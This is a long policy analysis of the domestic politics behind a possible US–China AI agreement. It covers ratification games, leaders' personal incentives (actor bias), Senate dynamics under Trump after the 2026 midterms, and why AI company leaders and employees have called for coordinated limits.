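Most models of an AI race focus on cheating, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. He contrasts it with involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a promise but can't get it ratified. For example, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change.

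Inspections and penalties can discourage cheating, but they don't help a president who can't get 67 votes in the Senate. Other governments then need evidence that the Senate will approve the deal, or a smaller promise that the president can keep without it. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to convince Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that Carter could do it by 1981.

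It can be hard to tell which kind of defection has occurred, because a leader who has lost interest in a deal can let it fail at home and blame the legislature. If the Senate rejected an AI treaty, Beijing would have to guess whether the president had tried hard to pass it.

Leaders who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would not sign treaties that were certain to fail. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) therefore treats hidden information about domestic preferences as crucial to explaining failed ratifications. Suppose that the highest treaty the pivotal senator will accept is equally likely to be 34 or 40, and that Beijing makes the only offer. Beijing gains one unit for each point above 30 and nothing if the treaty fails. An offer of 34 is certain to pass and gains Beijing 4. An offer of 40 passes half the time and gains it 5 on average. Beijing therefore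 offers 40, and the Senate rejects it half the time, although a treaty at 34 would have passed.

Iida finds that polling people before the negotiations can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint. If senators were asked in advance what they would accept, one who would accept 40 but prefers a looser treaty would have a reason to claim a limit of 34.

### What a decision-maker personally gains or loses

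Some deals fail even though they could have passed at home. Putnam cites the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. By his account, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have supported ratification with certain reservations. Britain and France were willing to accept those reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson would not. A president's preferences can therefore block a deal, which is why the strictness example gives the president a separate range.

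Putnam thinks that leaders negotiate to improve their standing at home, to get domestic policies they already wanted, or to serve their own idea of the national interest. He doesn't offer a way to measure how far these motives take a leader from what is good for the country. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure this with "political bias", which is the share of a war's benefits that goes to the person whose decision counts, divided by that person's share of the costs.

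A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war the way the whole country would. The bias might be above 1 for a general who would control much of the conquered territory, and below 1 for an elected leader who would lose office after a defeat.

For example, suppose two countries are equally rich and each has an even chance of winning a war. The war would destroy 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner would take 30% of the loser's. On average, each country would gain 15% and lose 25%, so neither would benefit from fighting. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gain double, as 30%, which is more than the 25% loss, and so wants to fight.

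A payment can still prevent this war if the other country's leader has a bias of 1. The aggressive leader counts the payment double too, so anything over 2.5% of a country's wealth is enough, and the other country would pay up to 10% to avoid fighting. If both leaders have a bias of 2, both want to fight and no payment will stop them. Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if each side can rely on the other to keep the peace afterwards. Otherwise, even unbiased leaders may fight.

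Voters may have reason to choose a biased leader, because such a leader can demand larger payments from abroad. When payments are possible, at least one of the two countries in the model chooses a biased leader. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the analysis to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In that paper, war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay, so a period of peace does not prove that the leader's interests match the country's.

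Jackson and Morelli were not writing about AI, but a similar ratio can be used in the race-or-pause game, where L is the loss a nation suffers in a catastrophe. Suppose a decision-maker receives *a* times the nation's gains, including those from a mutual pause, and bears *c* times its losses. The actor bias is then *a/c*.

If the other state pauses, racing is worth 90*a* − 0.1*c*L to this person and pausing is worth 40*a*, so racing is better when L is below 500*a/c*. If the other state races, racing is worth 40*a* − 0.2*c*L and pausing is worth −0.1*c*L, so racing is better when L is below 400*a/c*. These are the national thresholds of 500 and 400 multiplied by the actor bias.

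| Actor bias (*a/c*) | Races whatever the other state does | Pauses whatever the other state does | Choice at L = 300 | Choice at L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | L below 200 | L above 250 | Pause | Pause |
| 1 (the nation) | L below 400 | L above 500 | Race | Pause |
| 2 | L below 800 | L above 1,000 | Race | Race |

At L = 600, the nation does better by pausing, but a decision-maker with an actor bias of 2 would race. This could be a company founder who would receive an unusually large share of the profits from winning. At L = 300, the nation does better by racing, but a decision-maker with an actor bias of 0.5 would pause. This could be a politician who would get little credit for the gains and much of the blame for an accident. The second case is easy to overlook because people usually cite personal interests to explain recklessness. Both examples are hypothetical, and real executives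 and politicians may not fit them.

Actor bias also weakens one defence of the unitary-actor assumption, that everyone wants to avoid a sufficiently terrible catastrophe. This is still true in the game, but the catastrophe has to be worse before everyone agrees. Someone with an actor bias of 2 is certain to pause only when L is above 1,000, twice the national threshold.

A single ratio can understate the problem because it assumes that a person gets the same share of the gains whether the country races or pauses. Suppose that a company head gets twice the nation's gains from winning the race, but only the ordinary share of the gains from a mutual pause and of the losses. If the other state pauses, racing is worth 180 − 0.1L to the company head and pausing is worth 40, so the company head races whenever L is below 1,400. Compensation that doubled the company head's gain from a pause to 80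 would lower this threshold to 1,000.

Bias can also be confused with disbelief. A person with an actor bias of 2 who thinks L is 600 makes the same choices as an unbiased person who thinks it is 300, so watching someone race doesn't reveal which of the two they are. The unbiased person would change course after seeing good evidence that L is really 600. The biased person already believes that, and would need to bear a larger share of the losses, for instance through legal liability, or receive a smaller share of the gains.

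A leader's bias can come from the people who keep him or her in office. This is the main idea of selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders look after the winning coalition first. They can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards such as money or jobs, but if the coalition is large, they do better to provide things that benefit everybody.

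Suppose a leader can spend a budget of 100 on private rewards, or on a public project worth 1 to every citizen. With a winning coalition of 20 people, private rewards are worth 5 to each member, so the leader chooses those. With a coalition of 200, private rewards are worth only 0.5 each, so the leader chooses the project. As Jackson and Morelli summarise the theory, democratic leaders need larger coalitions, which are more expensive to keep satisfied. This makes losing a war worse for them, and they are generally less willing to fight. Jackson and Morelli consider the theory complementary to their own model, which is about bargaining with another country and doesn't explain how leaders keep their supporters.

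Selectorate theory implies that leaders with large coalitions have a reason to protect against an AI catastrophe, because that protection benefits everybody. They also have a reason to race, because economic growth and military security benefit many people too. A leader with a small coalition might race to enrich a few technology investors, or pause because a few generals fear losing control of their weapons. The theory can't predict whether a leader will sign an AI agreement without information about who is in the coalition and what they want.

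### Bargaining among officials

Officials influence a deal long before anyone ratifies it. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison described government policy as the result of bargaining among officials. Their jobs give them different priorities and information, and each has some power over part of the decision. The resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen. This account is known as the bureaucratic politics model.

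Putnam thought the approach promising but undeveloped. He thought its supporters had established that government departments' interests matter, but had not explained how bargaining inside one country connects with bargaining inside another. His article gives the example of the Law of the Sea negotiations, in which the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. The group that cares most about an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it, so if each department sets the country's position on its own issue, the combined package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad.

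The AI talks could have the same problem. If Commerce officials decided what to offer on chips, defence officials decided what to offer on military systems, and the intelligence agencies decided which sites foreign inspectors could see, each might refuse to give up anything it cared about. Beijing would then receive an offer well outside the range it would accept, even though the president would have compromised on each point. To avoid this, someone with authority over all the departments has to trade one issue against another.

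Ignoring this kind of bargaining can also lead one government to misread the other. The tighter chip rules may have come out on 16 November only because the departments had finished arguing about the draft. A Chinese analyst who took the timing for deliberate pressure might advise Xi to respond to a threat nobody intended.

### Can these models explain any outcome?

A modeller who can add players freely can explain almost anything after it has happened, by restating the outcome as a claim about a player. If the Senate approves a treaty at 35, the pivotal senator's ceiling must have been at least 35, and if the Senate rejects it, the ceiling must have been lower. Similarly, if a company races when L is 600, its head must have had a high actor bias.

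With one player per country, a modeller can also explain any decision to race or pause by choosing a suitable L, but these models have fewer numbers to adjust.

One reply is that a player with a veto can only shrink the set of possible deals. If Beijing accepts only treaties from 30 to 60, a treaty at 25 or 65 is impossible whatever a modeller believes about the senator. The senator could make one possible only if the parties added something else to the deal, such as farm purchases, which outsiders could often observe.

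It also helps that many of the numbers have no effect on the result. The strictness example has six, but the president's range covers all of Beijing's, so moderate changes to the president's range don't alter which deals are possible. A treaty is possible as long as the senator's ceiling is at least as high as Beijing's floor, so a researcher with limited time should look for evidence about those two numbers first.

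The better test is to fix the players and their interests before the outcome is known. Suppose Beijing and the president seem to be heading for a deal at 50, while the senator has voted against everything stricter than 40. The two-level model predicts an executive agreement rather than a treaty. A model with a single American player gives no reason to expect one form over the other. Putnam proposes a similar test for concessions. If leaders aim them at undecided legislators and interest groups, even when other concessions would be worth more to the country, that supports the two-level model over the unitary-actor assumption.

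Researchers can test actor bias in the same way. They could estimate an executive's share of the gains and losses from shareholdings, pay and legal liability before the executive decides, so that the estimate can't be adjusted to fit the decision. In the race-or-pause game with L at 600, an actor bias below 1.2 predicts a pause and one above 1.5 predicts racing, whatever the other state does. If the executive does the opposite, the estimate of the bias, the value of L or the model itself is wrong.

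Putnam reports a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who began with the usual assumption that each state is a unitary actor. They found that the top decision-makers were divided in half of their cases, and concluded that understanding the internal bargaining made predictions significantly better, especially about the least that each side would accept.

The same study shows how hard this is. Governments only occasionally tried to assess each other's internal politics. Putnam says the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries, even though their countries were allies with a free press. American and Chinese officials have less information about each other's politics.

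Putnam accepts that adding levels of approval eventually makes a model more complicated than it is worth. A reasonable rule is to include a player only if leaving that player out would change the prediction. Under this rule, a model of an AI treaty should include the pivotal senator. The Senate has no vote on a voluntary incident channel, so a model of one can leave the senator out, but it should include the company executives who decide which incidents to report.

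## What would a president and members of Congress gain or lose from an agreement?

A president or a senator could lose the support of voters and companies over an AI agreement even if it is good for the United States. A president might also want an agreement that does little for the country, because signing it would look like an achievement.

The Constitution prevents anyone from being elected president more than twice, so re-election is not a motive for Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. He may still care about his party's electoral chances, his place in history, economic growth, his donors, avoiding a disaster while he is in office, or not looking weak on China. Most of what he said and did in 2026 fits several of these motives.

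### Trump's record on AI limits

In January 2025 Trump spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) took this as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control of AI. That summer his administration published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts this with the Biden administration's view that the United States could lead the race but would not necessarily win it.

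By September 2026, Amodei and other company leaders were asking the government to help slow AI development. On 13 September, Trump warned against a slowdown but did not oppose some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026). The same month, he phoned Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, he told the audience that AI would not take over the world, then said, "The whole thing is a hoax." Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes him as saying that people who criticise AI are helping those who don't want it, possibly including China.

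On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In a CBS interview broadcast five days later, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", and added that he was open to working with Democrats on them. He did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he did not make clear how much regulation he would accept. He had already said something similar about guardrails in September,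 so the remark may not have been a response to the election.

### Which motives fit the record?

Trump usually gives economic and strategic reasons together. He told CBS that if the United States didn't have the technology, China would, and that this would be an enormous disadvantage. Someone who cared only about growth, or only about beating China, could have said the same thing.

There is less direct evidence about donors. Nearly three dozen business leaders, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, attended the White House dinner for Xi in September. Their attendance shows they have access to the president, but not that they changed his mind. Companies can also influence Congress through money and lobbying.

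Some advocates of an agreement think Trump's wish for a legacy could outweigh all this. Brundage and Werner point out that he promised to be a peacemaker and a unifier in his inaugural address. They think his preference for narrow deals based on shared interests could make an AI agreement with China easier, because he would not insist on settling wider disputes about values first. They wrote this in April 2025, well before he called fears about AI a hoax.

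Rufo Guerreschi, who runs a coalition campaigning for a global AI treaty, goes further. He claims that about a dozen people could persuade Trump to pursue a "Deal of the Century" with Xi, and that the deal would give Trump a legacy worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes. Guerreschi was trying to raise between $150,000 and $400,000 for a campaign to reach those people, so he had a reason to present the plan as feasible. Trump has since met Xi in May, September and November 2026 without agreeing to limit AI development. Nobody is known to have offered him such a deal at those meetings, so this doesn't disprove the claim. But a president who wants a legacy could also seek it by winning the AI race.

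Trump would respond to some offers differently depending on his motive. These predictions are rough and assume he has only one motive at a time.

| Motive | Binding limits on US companies alone | A joint statement with nothing to inspect | Verified limits on both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a catastrophe | Accept | Little interest | Accept |
| Legacy | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Economic growth | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
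| Support from AI donors | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Not looking weak on China | Refuse | Accept if it concedes nothing | Accept if the US keeps its lead |

Party success is missing from the table because its predictions depend on what voters want. So far, Trump has preferred a voluntary accord to binding limits at home, and has reached an unwritten understanding with Xi on military AI. This is some evidence against a strong fear of catastrophe, although he might be worried and still trust the companies to police themselves. It does not distinguish among the other four motives. His response to an offer of verified limits would distinguish legacy from growth and donors, which both predict the same choice. Distinguishing growth from donors would require a policy that helped the economy but hurt the companies that give him money.

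The timing of costs and benefits could also bias a president who has no special interest in AI. For example, suppose racing brings the country equal gains in each of the next ten years, but 90% of the expected losses from a catastrophe come after the first two years, because later systems are more dangerous. A president who cares only about the two years left in his term counts 20% of the gains and 10% of the losses. This gives him an actor bias of 2, which is enough to make him race in the earlier example where L is 600, even though the country would do better to pause. A president who cares about his reputation after leaving office would count more of the later losses.

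### Can a hawk make peace more easily?

Richard Nixon had spent his career opposing communism when he visited China in 1972. The phrase "only Nixon could go to China" refers to the idea that voters trust a hawk who makes peace with an enemy more than they trust a dove who does the same. If this is true and Americans see Trump as a hawk, he could sign an AI agreement with less political damage than a president known for wanting one.

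*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested the idea with survey experiments. In the spring of 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the two countries were in a dispute over the Arctic. The researchers randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had kept the existing policy. All the respondents then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

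Conciliation raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 for a hawkish one, an advantage of about 23 points for the hawk. When respondents then learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. When they learned that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some.

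Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it. They were also more likely to see the hawk as a moderate, whereas a dove who did the same could look like an extremist. Mattes and Weeks describe their results in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), which adds a November 2019 follow-up study of 1,455 people. Those respondents disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other country would keep its word. Americans who see Xi as a hawk might therefore be more suspicious of an AI deal, whatever they think of Trump.

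The experiment measures how the public reacts to a troop withdrawal, and people could react quite differently to AI limits. Respondents also knew nothing about the imaginary president beyond what the researchers told them, whereas most Americans already have strong opinions about Trump. When Mattes and Weeks (2018) applied their findings to his talks with North Korea, they thought his reputation could help him. According to an editors' note on their article, the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz were sceptical that he had a hawk's advantage.

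Trump's reputation on China is also mixed. He says America must beat China at AI, but he praises Huang, who has wanted to sell chips there. And 12 points is still a loss of support, even if much smaller than the dove's. It may matter less to a president who can't run again than to the members of Congress who have to defend his deal to voters.

### How long would an agreement last?

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 take part. A third route, besides a treaty or an executive agreement, is for Congress to approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. This takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, the number needed to end a filibuster (a delay that prevents a vote).

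President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Many observers considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of his presidency, according to Bower (2008). The United States had stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and did not resume them after the vote. But the treaty could not enter into force without American ratification, so its on-site inspections never became available. If the Senate rejected an AI treaty, American companies might still follow its limits for a while, but China would have no right to check whether they did.

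The Senate approved New START, President Barack Obama's treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. The treaty remained in force through Trump's first term. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Obama's administration treated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a set of political commitments, which made it even less formal than an executive agreement. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed, so it survived with the support of only 42. Trump abandoned it in May 2018 without needing a vote in Congress. Beijing has to consider that a future president could do the same to an AI agreement that Trump makes on his own.

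A later president can withdraw even from a treaty the Senate has approved. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. President George W. Bush left the first in 2002 and President Trump left the second in 2019, both without asking the Senate for permission. A president who wins two-thirds of the Senate mainly gains evidence that people in both parties support the deal, which makes it politically harder for a successor to leave.

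Laws that implement an agreement might last longer than the agreement. If Congress passed a law requiring AI companies to accept inspections, a president who left the agreement could not repeal the law alone, though he could enforce it less strictly. Congress could also refuse to pay for inspectors, which would weaken an agreement without rejecting it.

A short agreement doesn't need much of this protection. In Gan's example, monitoring a pause in AI development becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. A pause of that length beginning in December 2026 would end in July 2028, while Trump was still president. Beijing would have more reason to insist on a treaty if it had to give up something it couldn't easily get back, or if the limits were meant to last many years.

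### What do hawkish senators want in return?

A president with a reputation as a dove can still get an arms control treaty through the Senate, but has to offer senators more in return. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain this with a model in which the president knows whether the rival will keep the treaty and the pivotal senator does not. The senator can try to infer the rival's intentions from the president's decision to sign. This inference works if the president is a hawk, but a sufficiently dovish president wants to cut weapons anyway and would sign even if he expected the rival to cheat.

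In an example with invented numbers, each country has resources of 100 and spends 10 on its military. A treaty would cut that spending to 5. Each country can use the rest of its resources for other purposes. The two countries divide an international prize, such as influence, in proportion to their military spending. The dovish president values the whole prize at 24, and the pivotal senator values it at 60.

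| | No treaty | Both keep the treaty | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 102 | 107 | 103 |
| Pivotal senator | 120 | 125 | 115 |

If the rival cheats, it spends 10 against America's 5 and gets two-thirds of the prize. The president still does slightly better than with no treaty, because he values the savings more than the lost influence. So a senator can't infer from his signature whether the rival will comply, and one who thinks compliance is less than 50% likely will vote no. A president who valued the prize at 60 would sign only if he expected compliance, so that senator could support the same treaty if he signed it.

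The dovish president can solve this problem with the help of a senator who specialises in defence and has access to the same information as the president. Senators who know less about the subject will follow this senator's endorsement. Kreps and colleagues find that the endorsement remains convincing even if everyone knows the president gave something in return for it, as long as they can see how much.

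Suppose a hawkish specialist values the prize at 90 and gains 8 from denying a victory to a president of the other party. Having no treaty is worth 143 to her, a safe treaty (one that both sides keep) is worth 140, and an unsafe treaty (one that the rival breaks) is worth 125. She needs concessions worth at least 3 to endorse the safe treaty and at least 18 to endorse the unsafe one. The president gains 5 from the safe treaty and 1 from the unsafe one, so he would make the concessions she needs for the safe treaty but not for the unsafe one. If she endorses the treaty for a small concession, her colleagues can infer that it is safe.

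A president usually wins an endorsement by agreeing to more military spending in an area that the treaty doesn't cover. President Jimmy Carter needed an endorser for the SALT II treaty, a 1979 agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn offered his support in return for a large increase in the defence budget. Carter wanted real growth of 3% a year, while Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4% to 5%. In December, Carter announced about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty.

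Obama promised to fund nuclear modernisation to win Senate support for New START. He pledged $80 billion when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, and raised the total to $85 billion after Republicans made gains in that year's midterm elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whose endorsement he most wanted, still withdrew his support. Obama kept the spending in place and won over another Republican, Bob Corker.

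The two Republican presidents in the study had an easier time. Nixon agreed to spend more on a new submarine and a bomber to win the military's support for SALT I in 1972, but his administration wanted these anyway. The Senate approved Bush's 2002 nuclear treaty with Russia with no votes against it, although its verification was weaker than New START's. The four cases fit the prediction that doves have to make larger concessions to win support, but they are too few to settle the question, especially since relations with Moscow also changed between them.

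On AI, a dove would be someone who wants to restrain American companies even if China doesn't restrain its own. Trump has said the opposite, so if he did sign verified limits, senators could infer that he expected China to comply. But if he wanted a historic deal for its own sake, he might sign even if he expected China to cheat. Wanting a legacy would therefore make him more willing to reach an agreement, but give senators less reason to trust it.

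An acceptable concession is also harder to find for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is the kind of expert a president would have to win over. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he supports a narrow dialogue on safety if the United States also closes the gaps in its export controls. He thinks closing them could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months, giving China a stronger reason to accept limits. He also thinks that, for now, any agreement limiting Chinese AI would be impossible to verify.

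Tighter chip controls might win over senators who share his views, but China has been asking for the controls to be relaxed since the Geneva talks. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that a foreign government could back out if it dislikes the concessions a president makes to win support at home. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the extra defence spending under Carter and Obama. Beijing probably would object to chip controls, so a president might do better to offer senators more funding for cyber defence.

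### What senators have said, and why

Three senators gave Semafor different views of AI talks with China after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them as a way to reach "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted more detail. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was wary because he doubted that China could be trusted and expected it to steal intellectual property. All three were talking about a dialogue, so even Lankford's support is weak evidence of how he would vote on a treaty that limits American companies.

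Blumenthal's answer also shows that wanting strict rules at home is different from wanting an agreement with China. In 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Werbach notes that Hawley has proposed making AI companies liable for harm, while Ted Cruz has proposed letting them apply for exemptions from regulations.

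These senators may simply believe what they say, but senators also have elections to win and positions in the Senate to use. The SALT II debate has examples of both. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties. In May 1979, White House staff warned Carter that Baker was considering a 1980 presidential run and would demand large, well-publicised concessions for his support. Baker came out against the treaty the following month. Nunn's motive was easier to see, because he said openly that he wanted more defence spending and treated his vote as a way to get it.

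A senator on the Armed Services Committee may know more than other senators about whether China could cheat. But membership gives the senator a reason to ask for more weapons, and senators who already favour a strong military may be more likely to join. Such a senator would therefore probably be sceptical of an AI treaty even without worrying information about China.

Partisanship causes a similar problem. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory can behave exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such wish, so a single vote isn't enough to tell them apart. Comparing how the same senator reacts to similar agreements from presidents of different parties would help. A Democrat who praised Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi on nuclear weapons but attacked Trump's broader one on military AI might be acting out of partisanship, though the lack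 of a written text would also be a fair objection. Senators about to retire are also useful to study because they no longer have to worry about voters.

### What do voters want?

Public opinion would matter more to these senators if voters cared about the details of AI policy. Guerreschi writes that 77% of US voters support a strong international AI treaty and that 63% think humans are likely to lose control of AI. He doesn't name the polls or give the wording of the questions, so these figures are weak evidence. People who like the idea of a treaty might also change their minds if they heard it would slow the economy or depend on trusting China. Respondents in Mattes and Weeks's experiment disapproved of conciliation towards China even when a hawk chose it.

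Even real public support may put little pressure on the Senate. Shortly before the New START vote, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A senator who voted against it could expect few of those supporters to notice. An AI agreement might get more attention because the technology affects people's jobs, but the 2026 midterms are weak evidence of this. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result mainly to anger about high prices and the war with Iran.

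### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi still undecided the day after the election. They will take control of both houses in January 2027, the first time Trump has faced Democratic majorities in both. They will choose the committee chairs and decide when the Senate votes, so they could delay a treaty. In 2010, after hearings showed how much opposition New START faced, Foreign Relations Committee chair John Kerry postponed a vote on it until later that year.

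The new majority can also make the talks harder for the officials who run them. *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate the Treasury. They will be able to demand documents and call officials to testify. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the AI talks. If he expects Democrats to question him about every concession, he may offer China less, or keep the agreement too informal to need their approval.

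A treaty will need votes from both parties. If Democrats hold 54 Senate seats and all vote for it, it also needs 13 of the 46 Republicans to reach the required 67 votes. About 32% of Republican senators supported New START, and a similar share would bring the total to about 69. Only 7% supported the Test Ban Treaty, which would give about 57.

Those were Democratic presidents' treaties, though, and Trump could probably count on more Republican votes. During SALT I, one of Nixon's advisers remarked that the Republican right had "nowhere else to go". If 41 of the 46 Republicans backed a treaty that Trump had signed, he would still need 26 Democrats, nearly half of them. Approval by ordinary law would take only 19 Senate Democrats and a House majority. Nixon won more than two-thirds of the Senate in 1972, with 88 votes for each of his two SALT agreements in a chamber with 55 Democrats, but the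 parties were much less divided then.

Democrats who want AI limits would have to decide whether to help Trump get credit for them. He would need their votes for a treaty, but they can't easily impose limits without him, because overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses. They could ask for stricter AI rules at home in return for supporting his agreement with China. If he refused, he could still sign an executive agreement, but Congress would not have to pay for it or pass any laws it required.

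## What do the leaders of AI companies want from an agreement?

Even with the Senate's approval, a president would need AI companies to carry out an agreement with China. In 2026 several of these companies' leaders asked for limits on AI development, even though they make money by building better models. Their motives matter because a leader who fears an accident might keep to the limits, while one who mainly wants to hold back competitors might cheat.

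### Why a company might want limits on itself

American AI companies compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies, and they have to earn a return for their investors. They also bear only part of the harm from an accident, because their shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

Suppose an accident would cost the country 1,000 and the company 60. A safety test that costs 5 and makes an accident one percentage point less likely saves the country 10 on average, but saves the company only 0.6. The company has no financial reason to run the test unless the law makes it pay for more of the damage.

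A limit that applies to everyone is different. In an example with invented numbers, two American companies and one Chinese company share a market worth 90 in profits, and each chooses whether to develop AI fast or slowly. If all three choose the same speed, each gets 30. If only one slows down, it gets 10 and the others get 40 each. If two slow down, they get 15 each and the third gets 60. Each company that develops AI fast makes an accident 10 percentage points more likely, and an accident costs every company 60.

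| What happens | An American company's profit | Its average loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three go fast | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| It slows down alone | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Only the two American companies slow down | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| All three slow down | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| It goes fast and the others slow down | 60 | 6 | 54 |

If everyone goes fast, the company's payoff is 12. Slowing down alone would reduce that to −2, so it keeps going fast. It would also oppose an American law that slowed only the two American companies, because its payoff would fall to 9. But it would support an agreement that also bound the Chinese company, because its payoff would rise to 30. It would still have a reason to cheat, since going fast while the others kept to the limit would give it 54.

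The American company needs Beijing's cooperation only if the Chinese company is a strong competitor. If the Chinese company were further behind and got only 42 from going fast alone, the American companies would get 24 each, or 18 after the average loss from accidents. They would then support a purely American law. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead.

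### How limits can keep competitors out

A company that already leads the market can gain from a rule even if there is no danger of an accident. Suppose the rule costs every developer 5 a year. A leader that earns 30 can afford this, but a newcomer that expects to earn 4 will stay out of the market. If the newcomer would have taken 8 from the leader's profits, the rule leaves the leader 3 better off.

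Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a ten-person start-up couldn't comply with rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size.

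The start-up example is weak if the rules cover only the most capable models, which a ten-person company can't afford to train. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models above certain capability thresholds if they lack matching safeguards. Such a rule would be a bigger problem for a well-funded newcomer or for developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.

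Many of those open models are Chinese. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. MacCarthy notes that the United States might want to ban the Chinese models to protect its own companies, but he would rather have every model, American or Chinese, pass the same safety tests.

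### What company leaders and employees have asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

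Company leaders also supported the letter. Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Employees of those two companies therefore took little risk by signing.

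Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity that went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thought that limits would work only if they were international and that bad limits could make things worse.

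Employees who own shares in their company also profit when it succeeds, but they don't answer to investors and can leave for a competitor. This gives them some influence over executives. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but worries that some candidates mention safety only to get the job.

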